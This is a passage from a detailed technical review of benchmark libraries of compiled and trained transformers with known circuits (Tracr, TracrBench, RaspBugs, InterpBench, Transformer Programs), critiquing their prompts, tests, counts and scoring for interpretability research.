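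The third line has a bug. A map applies its function to one element at a time, so this line tries to take the length of the number 1, and Python raises an error because numbers have no length. If the tokens were words, the line would count the letters in each word. The right way to get the sequence length, as in DeepMind's guide to Tracr, is to take the width of a selector that is true everywhere. With that change, the program returns 6 at every position, as intended.

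The written plan in the same answer is also wrong. It defines each element's count as the number of elements it is less than or equal to. For the 6 in the example, the count would be 1, because 6 is less than or equal to only itself. The element whose count equals the length would then be the smallest, so the plan describes finding a minimum, while the code is meant to find a maximum. The section for checking the plan still ends with the conclusion that no changes are needed, so the model's only complete example of a self-check approves a wrong plan and a program that crashes.

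#### Conflicting instructions

Other parts of the prompt contradict each other. The example in the description of aggregate uses a default of 0, but a later rule is to leave the default as None. Another example multiplies a count of 0 by a missing value and gives the result as None in one line and 0 in the next.

The prompt also forbids importing packages. Eleven of the tasks require trigonometric or hyperbolic functions, logarithms or exponentials, which Python programmers normally import from a package. Unless the test environment had already loaded one, a model that followed the rule would have had to write its own approximation of the sine function, for example.

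A capable model might work around the prompt's errors, especially since the examples probably included a correct length program. Still, GPT-4-turbo wrote its 57 correct programs using this particular prompt, and it might have written more with a corrected one.

#### The rule against averaging

Thurnherr and Scheurer tell the model to avoid any aggregate that reads from more than one position at a time, which affects what kind of programs the library contains. The model may use aggregate to move values around, but not to average them, and it may count with selector width.

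The rule guards against silent errors like the one in the running total. But it also excludes averages that Tracr handles correctly, such as the fraction of "x" tokens so far.

To follow the rule, a model would instead have to count the "x" tokens up to each position. The selector for that count depends on both the token and the index, so the program would first have to combine them into pairs, which requires a large table. This would make the three-line program longer and the network bigger.

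If a program follows the rule, each of its attention heads either copies a value from one position or counts positions. A counting head spreads its attention widely but extracts only a number. No head blends the contents of several positions, so these programs can't be used to test whether an interpretability method would recognise a head that does.

People did not have to follow the rule when writing their programs, but they had little reason to break it for these tasks. Only one task description involves an average, that of the first and last elements, and a program can compute it by fetching the two values separately and combining them in an MLP layer.

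The rule is also slightly too strict. On [6, 1, 6], the corrected maximum program reads from both 6s at once, but their average is still 6, and Tracr compiles the program correctly.

### Checking the answers

For the reported result, GPT-4-turbo saw all 20 examples and had five attempts at each task. This is *best-of-5* sampling, in which one correct attempt is enough. It can make a model look much more reliable than it is on a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of solving the task is

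$$1 - (1-p)^5$$

A model that succeeds in only 13% of its attempts at such a task would solve it about half the time if given five attempts. Best-of-5 is still a sensible measure for building a library, because a failed attempt does little harm if the checks catch it, although a wrong program that passes them does more.

Thurnherr and Scheurer verify the programs in five steps, with 1,000 test inputs of up to ten elements. A program must give the right outputs, and the transformer that Tracr compiles from it must match the program's outputs.

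Tests on this scale catch most errors but can miss rare ones. If an error affects one input in a thousand, 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of missing it. Errors are especially easy to miss in yes/no tasks, because one of the answers can be very rare. For example, suppose the task is to check whether all elements of a list are equal, and the test inputs are spread evenly over lengths 1 to 10, with ten equally likely tokens. On average, only 0.11 of the 1,000 inputs would have four or more elements that are all equal. An otherwise correct program that always answered "no" for lists of four or more elements would pass all 1,000 tests about nine times out of ten. Adding some lists of four or more identical elements to the tests would expose the error.

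The mistake in the prime check suggests a different problem. If the program's vocabulary included 1 or 4, almost any set of 1,000 inputs would contain them, and comparing the outputs with a correct list of primes would have revealed the mistake. So if the printed program is the one in the library, either the tests left out 1 and 4 or the expected outputs contained the same error.

### What the scores measure

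GPT-4-turbo wrote 57 of 101 RASP programs correctly (56%). The success rate was 96% when the tasks called for ordinary Python instead. The algorithms themselves were therefore easy for models of that generation, and most of the difficulty came from RASP and the compiler.

The palindrome check shows how large the difference can be. In Python, it takes a single comparison of the list with its reverse. In RASP, one way to write it is:

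```
length   = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, true))
opposite = length - indices - 1
mirror   = aggregate(select(indices, opposite, ==), tokens)
differs  = 1 if tokens != mirror, else 0
ones     = map(1, indices)
errors   = selector_width(select(differs, ones, ==))
output   = 1 if errors == 0, else 0
```

For the input [1, 2, 3, 1], the first three lines produce the reversed list, [1, 3, 2, 1]. The two lists differ at the middle two positions, so `differs` is [0, 1, 1, 0]. Each entry shows only whether the tokens at that position differ, so the remaining lines count the mismatches across the whole list. There are two, so the output is 0 at every position. The programmer has to compute the length, the reversal and the final result in separate steps, each with its own selector.

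The 44 failures could include both wrong algorithms and correct ones that Tracr can't compile. The total doesn't separate the two, so it doesn't show whether the models needed a better grasp of RASP or a compiler that accepts more programs.

Counting all tasks equally also gives the palindrome check the same weight as the prime check. Thurnherr and Scheurer measure difficulty by the number of RASP functions in a program, because the number of lines can be misleading. Their prime check has seven lines but only one RASP function. The program for sorting a list without duplicates is shorter but has four, and the palindrome program above has ten. Written as a weighted average, the difficulty-weighted score is

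$$S = \frac{\sum_i d_i\, c_i}{\sum_i d_i}$$

where *d*ᵢ is the number of RASP functions in program *i*, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the model solved the task and 0 if it didn't. GPT-4-turbo's score was 0.29, about half its unweighted success rate of 0.56. With this formula, the programs it failed must have had about three times as many RASP functions, on average, as the ones it solved.

GPT-4o, another OpenAI model from 2024, scored slightly higher, at 0.31. A few of the longer programs could account for this small difference.

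The large share of tasks that need no attention helps explain the gap between the two measures. If GPT-4-turbo solved the 50 clear cases at the 96% rate for Python, which is plausible because nearly all the work in them is ordinary Python, it would have solved 48 of them. Its other 9 successes would then come from the remaining 51 tasks, a rate of 18%. The true split may be different, but the low weighted score also suggests that the model had most trouble with programs that move or compare information between positions, the programs that a library for studying attention needs most.

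### No retest with newer models

All of these scores come from models released in 2024. Nobody appears to have published a retest with models from 2025 or 2026, and the old success rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

*The Shape of a Program* (2026), the closest recent work, covers methods that reconstruct programs from traces, which are records of what a program does when it runs. Its three test languages are RASP, a language for manipulating lists and a language for moving around a grid. TracrBench sets a different problem, in which a model starts from a description in words and has to find an algorithm that the compiler will accept. Success at reconstructing programs from traces would not show that a model can do this.

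In 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* used TracrBench programs only to train more networks. It did not test whether language models could write the programs.

A useful retest would need a corrected prompt and separate results for tasks with and without attention. It would also need new tasks, because TracrBench has been public since 2024 and newer models may have trained on its programs.

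## Libraries made by random generation and mutation

TracrBench has only 121 programs because each one had to be written for a specific task. A library can be far larger if its programs don't have to do anything useful. A script can join RASP operations at random, or change parts of a working program, and Tracr can then compile the results into transformers.

The main reason to generate so many programs is to train a *decompiler*, a neural network that takes another network's weights as input and outputs its program. Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, calls this a meta-model, the general term for a model that takes another model's weights as input. A hand-written procedure could also reverse Tracr, but it would work only on compiled transformers, so Baker trained a network in the hope that the method would carry over to transformers with learned weights.

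### Joining operations at random

Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, start each program with a pool of two variables, tokens and indices. Their script picks one of five RASP functions, favouring those common in handwritten programs, and fills the function's inputs with suitable variables from the pool. The result joins the pool, so later lines can use it. After a set number of lines, the script removes variables from the pool once it has used them. Most functions take several inputs and return one result, so the pool shrinks until a single variable is left, which becomes the program's output.

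The script then discards programs that Tracr can't compile, programs longer than 15 lines, and programs with more than two maps over two sequences, which can take minutes to compile. It also discards programs that fail Tracr's validator on test inputs. The validator check removes programs in which a head averages several numbers, as does the rule against averaging in the TracrBench prompt. About 533,000 programs of 5 to 12 lines remained.

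Baker's script adds lines to a program until it reaches a target length, favouring recent variables as inputs. It then takes the variable at the end of the longest chain as the output and deletes every line that doesn't contribute to it. Writing a program takes about 10 milliseconds, but compiling one with 30 operations takes 200 milliseconds on average, and some compilations never finish. Baker stops any compilation that has run for longer than 60% of the earlier ones did, so programs that compile quickly are overrepresented in the library. The library began with 300,000 programs and grew to 900,000.

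Random programs often do less than their length suggests. One of Baker's printed examples has eight lines, shown here with clearer names and with *k* and *m* for the constants:

```
shifted = indices - k
zero    = tokens - tokens
square  = shifted * shifted
flag    = zero or m
every   = select(indices, zero, true)
middle  = aggregate(every, indices)
early   = select(square, middle, <)
output  = aggregate(early, flag)
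```

The second line subtracts each token from itself, so the result is always 0 and `flag` has the same value at every position of every input. The last line averages copies of that value. The tokens therefore don't affect the output, but the input's length can, because `early` may select nothing at some lengths.

Baker acknowledges that many of the programs give the same output for every input. This matters little for training a decompiler, which has to recover a program's lines from the weights, but it makes those programs useless for testing a circuit finder. Replacing signals with those from another prompt of the same length never changes the output, so even an empty circuit would get a perfect faithfulness score.

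Thurnherr and Riesen ran 10,000 of their programs on 1,000 inputs to check how many behaved identically. About 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program, although only about 5% were exact duplicates in code. The 10,000 programs therefore computed at most about 7,000 different functions, since about 4,000 programs each had a function of their own and the other 6,000 shared at most 3,000 functions.

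### What the decompilers recovered

Thurnherr and Riesen based their decompiler on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model. One half reads the weights, one matrix at a time, and the other half writes the program, one token at a time. They tested it on 1,000 new random programs. In one test, the decompiler predicted each token given the correct program up to that point. In the other, it was given only the tokens it had already written.

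| Share of decompiled programs | Given the correct beginning | Working alone |
|---|---|---|
| identical to the original | 30% | 26% |
| compile without error | 60% | 91% |
| give the same outputs as the original | 41% | 73% |

The paper's abstract reports exact copies for more than 30% of programs and equivalent programs for more than 70%, but these figures come from different tests. Someone decompiling an unknown network can't supply the correct beginning of the program, so the relevant results are 26% for exact copies and 73% for equivalent programs.

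Some inexact answers are as good as exact ones. For example, the decompiler wrote "*x* if *x* is positive, otherwise 0" where the original took the absolute value of *x*. The input was a selector width, which is never negative, so Tracr would build the same lookup table for both.

In other cases, the decompiler's program gives the same outputs as the original but uses a different algorithm, so it correctly describes what the network does but not how the network computes it. The 73% also lacks a baseline. Thurnherr and Riesen don't report how many test programs had a constant output, or how well a decompiler would score by always guessing the most common function. They also don't mention removing test programs whose functions occur in the training set, and with 533,000 training programs the overlap is probably large.

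Baker trained decompilers on three kinds of network: unmodified Tracr models, Tracr models compressed with Lindner and colleagues' method, and models with all their weights trained from scratch to imitate the layers of a compiled model.

| Networks | Number | Tokens correct | Whole programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| compiled | about 900,000 | 73% | 0.4% |
| compressed | 150,000 | 66% | 0.3% |
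| trained from scratch | 71,000 | 60% | 0.0% |

Getting a whole program right is much harder than getting most of its tokens right. If errors were independent, a decompiler that got 96% of tokens right would reproduce a 32-token program about a quarter of the time. Baker's decompiler also predicted all the lines at once, so it couldn't use earlier lines to predict later ones. This may explain much of the gap between its 0.4% and Thurnherr and Riesen's 26%, though Thurnherr and Riesen's programs were also shorter.

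Baker's decompiler had the most trouble with maps. Tracr puts maps that can run in parallel into the same MLP layer, which makes it hard to tell from the weights how many there were.

The drop from compiled to trained networks is hard to interpret because the number of examples also fell. Compressing the 150,000 models took about 20,000 hours of processor time. Baker kept a compressed model only if it matched the original's outputs more than 90% of the time and its layers stayed close to the original's. The second condition was necessary because a network can easily match a constant output without following the program.

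Lauro Langosco, one of Baker's supervisors, pursued the same idea with Baker and other colleagues. Atkinson (2024) reports in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that they used meta-models to generate RASP code from Tracr models and to detect trojans (planted hidden behaviours) in image models.

### Mutating six programs

Mutation starts from programs that already perform a recognisable task. Silva, Thorén and Monperrus (2025), in *Gradient-Based Program Repair*, mutated six of Weiss and colleagues' programs to build RaspBugs, a collection of 1,466 faulty RASP programs with their compiled transformers. The original programs sort tokens, reverse a sequence, count how often each token occurs, order tokens by frequency, and check whether brackets balance, with one program for a single kind of bracket and another for two kinds.

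Their 15 mutation operators make small changes, such as replacing a plus with a minus, adding 1 to an index or swapping one comparison for another. A mutant can contain several changes. The program for counting tokens shows how little a mutation may alter:

```
same   = select(tokens, tokens, ==)    # original
same   = select(tokens, tokens, >=)    # mutant
output = selector_width(same)
```

On the input a, c, d, b, a, d, the original returns 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 and the mutant returns 6, 3, 2, 4, 6, 2. For each token, the mutant counts the tokens in the input that are the same letter or a later one in the alphabet, much as the sorting program begins by counting smaller numbers. This makes it wrong as a token counter but valid as a program for another task. With a vocabulary of four letters, the two compiled networks differ only in the table that determines which tokens the attention head selects,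 where 6 of the 16 entries change from false to true.

Each mutant ends in one of four ways:

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| FAILED_MUTATION | the mutated program does not run |
| UNCOMPILABLE | Tracr cannot compile it |
| CORRECT_MODEL | it compiles, but the change has no effect on its behaviour |
| BUGGY_MODEL | it compiles and gives wrong outputs |

Silva and colleagues kept only the last group. They don't report the sizes of the other three, so the share of mutants that Tracr couldn't compile is unknown.

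A mutant qualifies only if the program and its compiled model fail on the same inputs. This is weaker than requiring the same outputs. For example, a mutation could change `==` to `<=` in the third line of the four-line sorting program. On [3, 1, 2], the last line then averages the smallest number, then the smallest two, then all three, so the program returns [1, 1.5, 2]. As with the running total, the compiled model can't represent 1.5 and outputs a whole number instead. Both are wrong on this input, so the pair could pass the check even though the model doesn't implement its program correctly.

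The mutants also vary in how much of the original behaviour they keep. Their median accuracy on the original task is 2%, the mean is 37% and the maximum is 98%. High accuracy can be misleading for the bracket checkers. With one kind of bracket, only 64 of the 2,044 strings of length 2 to 10 balance, so a mutant that always answered "unbalanced" would be 97% accurate.

Silva and colleagues built the collection to test a method of repairing programs. They compile a faulty program into a transformer, then train the weights to correct its outputs. This worked for most mutants of five of the six programs. The repaired transformers are no longer ground-truth models, because no known program describes their new weights. Silva and colleagues leave decompiling them to future work.

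### One program for each behaviour

The RASP dataset in *The Shape of a Program* excludes constant programs and has 5,816 programs for training and 2,500 for testing. No two programs behave the same way, so every test program computes a function absent from the training set. The inputs are sequences of 16 numbers from 1 to 18.

Each program is very small, either a single operation or a combination of two simple ones, such as the sum of a token and its neighbour. Counting the options in the published grammar gives 86,525 possible programs. If the dataset covers all of them, removing constants and duplicates left only about one in ten.

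The range of mechanisms is also narrow. About 90% of the programs that the grammar allows neither shift nor count tokens, so they are elementwise and need no attention. The share among the 8,316 programs in the dataset may differ. No program can use the result of one attention step in another, which rules out the two-step sorting program.

A second version of the dataset replaces half of the programs with longer equivalents. For example, "equals 5" becomes the minimum of "at least 5" and "at most 5", where each test gives 1 for yes and 0 for no. This version tested whether a model that reconstructs programs from traces would recover the shorter forms. The added code made up about 20% of all tokens, and the best of four models removed 19.8%.

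The longer form adds nothing in that experiment, because the traces are the same. But Tracr would compile the two forms into different networks. The short form needs only one MLP layer, and the long form needs two, one for the two tests and one for the minimum. Such pairs would be a good test for interpretability methods, since a method that relied only on outputs would give the same explanation for both networks and be wrong about at least one. Keeping one program per behaviour removes these pairs from a library.

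### Number and variety

One objection to random programs is that they are hard to understand and look nothing like algorithms anyone would want to run. Thurnherr and Riesen concede that they are hard to understand, writing that a person can need several minutes to work out what even a 5- to 12-line program does. For TracrBench, Thurnherr turned to named tasks instead.

The objection matters most when people have to judge explanations. It matters less for training a decompiler, where the alternative is a curated set thousands of times smaller. Atkinson's work with small recurrent networks, each with about 5,000 weights, gives a rough idea of how many examples training can require. Some of the networks had learned to accept any string of a's, and others only strings of a's with even length. A small meta-model needed more than 100,000 of these networks to tell the two kinds apart reliably, and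 writing a whole program is much harder than choosing between two labels.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, decompile transformers without training examples. They rewrite a trained transformer directly as a RASP program, then look for a small part of that program that is sufficient.

Where training is necessary, the variety of the examples matters as well as their number. With 300,000 compiled programs, Baker's decompilers overfitted, meaning they kept improving on the training programs while getting worse on new ones. Tripling the number of programs reduced the overfitting but did not eliminate it. On the measure used in training, the gap between training programs and new ones closed only after Baker also allowed numbers as inputs, which widened the range of programs. Even then, the decompiler exactly reproduced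 about 10% of the training programs and only 0.4% of the new ones.

Baker also quadrupled the dataset of 150,000 compressed models by training each one a little longer and saving three more versions, but the versions were too similar to be useful. Atkinson had more success with copies in an experiment on image classifiers. Each copy had its hidden units reordered along with their weights, which changes how the weights are arranged but not what the network does. Adding these copies raised the share of cases in which the right answer was among the meta-model's top ten guesses from 47% to 86%. The copies taught the meta-model to ignore the order of the hidden units, which Baker's slightly different versions could not do.

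The size of RaspBugs is harder to interpret, because its 1,466 programs descend from six. If an interpretability method handles one mutant of the sorting program well, it will probably handle the others well too. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in groups like this. With six groups of equal size, the number of independent programs that the collection is worth is roughly

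$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1466}{1 + 243\rho}$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between a method's scores on two mutants of the same program. If *ρ* is 0.1, the collection is worth about 58 independent programs, and if *ρ* is 0.5, about 12. The real groups are unequal, which lowers these figures further: 46 of the mutants come from the token counter and 331 from the checker for one kind of bracket.

The similarity between a program and its mutants is useful for some questions. The token counter and its mutant differ in one comparison, so a researcher can check whether a method detects only that change. Two random programs differ in too many ways for this test.

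The resemblance matters when researchers divide the collection into training and test sets. A decompiler trained on 1,200 of the mutants and tested on the rest would only have to detect small edits to six familiar programs. Holding back every mutant of one program would be a fairer test, but it would leave only five original algorithms for training.

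## InterpBench: training networks to follow the written programs

The weights that Tracr calculates are mostly zero and look very different from those of a trained network. Thurnherr and Scheurer therefore recommend compiled models for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them. A method tuned on such weights may fail on trained ones.

Gupta and colleagues measured the difference for the program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens. They compared histograms of network weights using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical histograms. The divergence was 6.87 between the compiled model and a network trained on the same task in the ordinary way, and 0.16 between the ordinary network and one trained to follow the program.

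To train a network to follow a written program, InterpBench first matches each component of the compiled circuit with a component in the same layer of a new network. It runs both networks on one input, replaces the signals of one matched pair of components with their signals from another input, and penalises any difference between the two outputs. It also swaps signals in the new network's unmatched components and penalises any change in the output. A third penalty, for wrong answers on ordinary inputs, keeps the new network accurate.

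A histogram shows only how common each size of weight is, so shuffling a network's weights would not change it. Gupta and colleagues therefore also compared behaviour. They ran the circuit finder ACDC at several thresholds, replaced everything it rejected with average signals, and measured the remaining accuracy. Across five tasks, results for ordinary networks correlated at 0.80 with those for the new networks and at 0.57 with those for the compiled models. In both comparisons, all the networks were the same size as the compiled model. The released networks usually have extra attention heads, so these figures describe the training method better than the library.

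### How well the known circuits hold up

The first 16 models did well on the kind of swap used in training. Swapping a single component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs in the model for "x" tokens and at most 4% in any other model.

The models did worse when Gupta and colleagues replaced all the outside components with their average signals at once. Two models stayed at 100% accuracy, but the one that copies its input fell to 63%, and the one for "x" tokens fell to 0%. In the "x" task, an answer counted as wrong if it was off by 0.05 or more. Accuracy was 84% with a tolerance of 0.25, but that is generous for a fraction between 0 and 1.

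Replacing a constant signal with its average changes nothing, so some of the outside signals must vary. Together they affect the output, though none has much effect alone. Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many signals at once can push any network into states it never normally reaches. Even so, a researcher who used this test to judge a proposed circuit could reject the correct one.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, identified a possible flaw in the training. If it swaps only one outside component at a time, two outside heads can carry the same information, so that either one compensates when the other is swapped. They fixed this by including each outside component in a swap with 50% probability, so several usually change together. Gupta and colleagues adopted this method for the models they added later, but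 they report the all-at-once test only for the first 16.

### Counting the models

Gupta and colleagues report that the library contains 86 models. They wrote 26 of the programs with GPT-4, took 59 from TracrBench, and specified one circuit by hand for completing "John gave a drink to" with the right name.

One of the 26 GPT-4 programs appears to be counted twice. Case 19, which removes consecutive duplicates, is in both the list of 16 models used for the paper's evaluation and the list of 69 added afterwards. That leaves 25 GPT-4 programs and 84 RASP programs in total. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) also counts 84 RASP models, plus two for the name task. The second name-task model, trained to predict every next token, appears in the metadata that the user iarcuschin posted to the library's repository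 in *Add new models*. The total of 86 is therefore right, but it is made up of 84 RASP models and two name-task models, not 85 and one. Case 39 also repeats the program for "x" tokens with longer inputs.

The circuit for the name task is a simplified version of the one that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. One step detects the repeated name, the next passes this information on, and the last raises the score of every other name. Each step corresponds to a whole layer of a six-layer network, so researchers can't use the model to test whether a method finds the right head within a layer.

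### The missing TracrBench programs

The 59 programs from TracrBench are not representative of the full set. The table sorts them by what the output at each position depends on, the same rule as for TracrBench, and compares them with the 101 tasks that Thurnherr and Scheurer list.

| What the output depends on | In TracrBench | In InterpBench | Examples of missing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| its own token | 43 | 40 | identity, wrap into a range |
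| its own index, with or without its token | 8 | 3 | index parity, increment by index |
| its own token and index, and the length of the input | 4 | 4 | none |
| a few tokens at places fixed by index and length | 24 | 5 | rotate left, swap first and last |
| tokens across the whole input | 21 | 6 | sort, rank, median, palindrome check |
| unclear | 1 | 0 | alternate elements with indices |

The divisibility check was unclear in TracrBench, but InterpBench's description specifies "each number", so the first row includes it. The third column adds up to 58 because it leaves out one model, which replaces one specific token with another and matches none of the 101 descriptions. That model may come from one of the 20 programs in the TracrBench prompt.

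Counting that model, 44 of the 59 tasks (75%) need no attention, compared with about half of those in TracrBench. InterpBench includes 43 of the 51 listed tasks that clearly need no attention, but only 15 of the 49 that need it.

The library has no model for sorting or ranking. It has one that counts how many numbers are smaller than each number, which is the first half of the sorting program, but none for the second half, which moves each number to its place. Khan and colleagues mention sorting among the library's tasks, but the closest match is a program that reverses a list if it is already in ascending order.

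Gupta and colleagues do not explain the omissions, but they may have prepared these programs and then failed to train good enough networks. Cases 58 and 60 are the tasks immediately before and after sorting in TracrBench's list, so sorting would be case 59 and ranking case 61. Both numbers are missing. All 59 released models score at least 99.9% on ordinary accuracy and on both kinds of swap, and the metadata give 99.9% as the threshold for ending training early. If Gupta and colleagues dropped every model below that level, the library is biased towards programs that are easy to train, which would explain why so few of them use attention.

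A few omissions probably have simpler causes. The GPT-4 programs already included one for identity and one for counting how often each token occurs.

### What the networks compute

Some task descriptions overstate what the networks do. Case 20 is described as "Detect spam messages based on appearance of spam keywords". According to the metadata from iarcuschin, the network has two possible outputs and a vocabulary of 14 tokens, probably including two special ones. Its circuit seems to have a single component, since Gupta and colleagues report the same effect for every component in it. This component is presumably an MLP layer, so the network would label each of a dozen words as spam or not spam, without judging the message as a whole.

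Case 26 "creates a cascading effect by repeating each token in sequence incrementally". The network has 27 outputs, which matches the number of ways to pair three letters with nine positions. It most likely looks up a ready-made label for each pair, such as "ccc" for a "c" in third place. Case 34 calculates the ratio of vowels to consonants in a word, but each word is a single token, so the network never receives the letters. It maps what appear to be eight words to five ratios.

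The network for removing consecutive duplicates has three letters in its vocabulary and only three outputs, so it can't mark a token as removed. The program probably returns None for a removed token, but a compiled model can't output None. Gupta and colleagues train the new network to match the compiled model's outputs, so it would learn to give whatever letter the compiled model produced there.

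#### Fourteen functions, possibly one network

Many of the arithmetic tasks may have produced identical networks. The models that double, square or cube a number, or take its hyperbolic tangent or arctangent, each have 11 ordinary tokens and 11 outputs. The tokens are probably the numbers 0 to 10, because the factorial model has only 10 outputs, and 0! and 1! both equal 1.

These networks choose among numbered outputs and do not calculate a value. If the numbering follows the size of the values, any function that increases from 0 to 10 gives the same task:

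| Token | 0 | 1 | 2 | ... | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | 0 | 2 | 4 | ... | 20 |
| Squared | 0 | 1 | 4 | ... | 100 |
| Number of the output | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | ... | 11th |

The five models also have the same size, training settings and random seed. In validation, they all scored 100% for accuracy, 100% for swaps inside the circuit and 99.999% for swaps outside it. Nine other models have the same scores, and all nine are for functions that increase over this range, such as the square root and the exponential. The models for negation and arccosine, both decreasing functions, share a different set of scores, which are 100%, 99.961% and 99.916% in the same order.

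Comparing the weight files would show whether models with matching scores are identical networks. If they are, the 59 TracrBench models include at most 45 different networks, and averaging a method's results over all 59 would count one lookup table 14 times.

#### Lookup tables and moving parts

Some of the library is more complex. Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the models public in 2024 and found that some did not work as intended and others only memorised answers. They considered cases 3, 4, 18, 19 and 21 the most robust, and all five tasks depend on more than one token.

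Khan and colleagues labelled all 163 circuit components in the 84 RASP models by hand, using five roles. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, defines them as follows:

| Role | What the component does | Number |
|---|---|---|
| mapper | changes each position separately, with more than two possible results | 72 |
| combiner | merges two or more earlier signals | 33 |
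| aggregator | summarises several positions as a count, fraction or total | 32 |
| indicator | detects a yes/no property of the current token | 15 |
| router | moves content from one position to another | 11 |

The library has 43 attention components, the same as the number of aggregators and routers combined. Only 11 components move content between positions, so a method could misread all 11 and still read 93% of the library's components correctly.

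The labels can be used to test whether an agent correctly explains what each component does, which a list of circuit components can't. Khan and colleagues gave language-model agents the correct circuit and asked them to run experiments and explain each part. The agent that was best at choosing components' roles, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right for 79% of them, while always answering "mapper" would have scored 44%. Written explanations were harder, with a highest average score of 0.59 out of 1. The agent with that score, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, did describe the overall task correctly for 83% of the circuits, although its explanations of the parts were weaker.

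### Several circuits in one network

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small and that each runs only one algorithm, whereas a language model handles many subtasks at once. Many of the networks that need no attention have just 384 weights, not counting embeddings and outputs. The models also have too few features for testing sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating features that overlap in a network's signals.

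Gupta and colleagues argue that the library is still useful as a minimum standard, because a method that fails on these models will not give faithful results on large ones. Their own results weaken this argument. ACDC and a version of edge attribution patching with integrated gradients found the circuits about equally well, while plain edge attribution patching did worst. The plain version relies on gradients, which were very small in these networks, possibly because they were trained until they scored 100% on the swap tests. A method can therefore fail on InterpBench for a reason that would not affect it in a language model.

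Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to make the models more realistic by training several circuits into one network. The four tasks were checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets, removing consecutive duplicates, and removing any token that has appeared before. The circuits had separate attention heads but shared MLP layers. They hoped this would produce *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, as many neurons in ordinary networks do.

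The first token of each input identifies the task, and an otherwise unused head reads it. If one input is a string of letters and the other a string of brackets, a swap can change the task from letters to brackets. The program for brackets then receives letters, for which it has no rule. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced such tokens with random valid ones. This makes the combined program's answer partly arbitrary, but the network still has to learn it.

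Differences in input length caused another problem. If one task has inputs of 10 tokens and another has inputs of 15, an average over all tokens gives the longer task 60% of the weight in training. Using a length of 15 for every task avoided this.

They released the trained networks but ran out of time to train sparse autoencoders on them or check whether any neurons were polysemantic. They also noted that if an autoencoder failed to find the expected features, the cause could be either the autoencoder or the method used to train the network. Ground-truth models are meant to remove this uncertainty, but it remains whenever training only encourages a network to follow its program.

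The method also becomes harder to apply as networks grow. A two-layer network with four heads per layer has ten components. If its circuit uses one, the other nine form 511 possible groups to swap. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and Wang and colleagues' circuit uses 26 of them, so the other 118 form about 3 × 10³⁵ groups. Training on random groups would leave nearly all of them untested. Looking back on the project, Gupta wrote that "Things don't scale" and called the work "completely useless". That seems too harsh, since Khan and colleagues needed these models for their test. But nobody has used the method to plant a circuit in a large language model.

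### Six programs and 600 networks

InterpBench usually has one network for each program. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva used the training method to build a library with only six programs but 100 networks for each.

All six programs decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. With three numbers, the answer would be yes for [3, 1, 2] and no for [1, 2, 2]. Four of the programs sort the list and compare the result with the numbers 1 to 10 in order. The other two look for duplicates by counting. This is enough because only ten different numbers can occur, so a list of ten without duplicates must contain them all.

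The 100 networks for each program differ in architecture and weights. All 600 are at least 96% accurate. Only about one in 2,756 random lists is a permutation, so that figure is informative only if the test lists included many positive cases. It is also a lower standard than InterpBench's 99.9%, and a network that gets 4% of lists wrong does not follow its program on those lists.

Sun and Toneva wanted to test a method for deciding whether two networks run the same algorithm without first working out what it is. For networks A and B, the method creates a variant of each by changing components that don't affect its behaviour. It then checks whether A's internal signals are at least as similar to those of its own variant as to B's, and does the same for B. After *n* rounds, with *s* the number of times the network's own variant was at least as close, the score is

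$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

Each round has two comparisons. If A and B run the same algorithm, a network's own variant should be closer about half the time, so *s* is about *n* and the score is close to 1. If the algorithms differ, a network's own variant should always be closer, so *s* is 2*n* and the score is 0.

Networks trained on the same program had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The method thus clearly separated the two broad approaches and also detected similarities among the sorting programs. InterpBench could not have supported this test, because the test requires many networks known to share an algorithm.

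However, testing the method on 600 networks for one task shows little about how it would do on others. A library could include many networks for each of many tasks, but training them would take a lot of computing time. Gupta and colleagues trained most of their networks in about one to eight hours each on a single graphics processor. At that rate, training 100 networks for each of InterpBench's 84 RASP programs would take one processor about one to eight years.

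## Transformer Programs: learning the program by gradient descent

The networks in InterpBench follow their programs only as closely as training makes them. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) avoids this problem by restricting the architecture so that each part of the network can carry out only a simple rule, which gradient descent finds. A script can therefore convert the trained network, called a *Transformer Program*, into Python code that gives the same outputs.

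### Named variables and matching rules

As in a Tracr model, each variable in the residual stream has its own dimensions. A categorical variable can take *k* values and fills *k* dimensions. The stream starts with two variables, the token and the position, and each attention head adds another. With *L* layers and *H* heads per layer, the width is

$$(2 + L \times H) \times k$$

The smallest model in the paper has two layers with one head each, and *k* is 10. Its width is (2 + 2 × 1) × 10 = 40, with ten dimensions for the tokens, ten for the positions and ten for each head's output.

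Each head in a Transformer Program reads one variable for its keys, one for its queries and one for its values, whereas a head in an ordinary transformer can read any mixture of dimensions. Three gates choose these variables, one gate for each. A gate is a row of 0s with a single 1. If the available variables are tokens and positions, the gate (0, 1) chooses positions.

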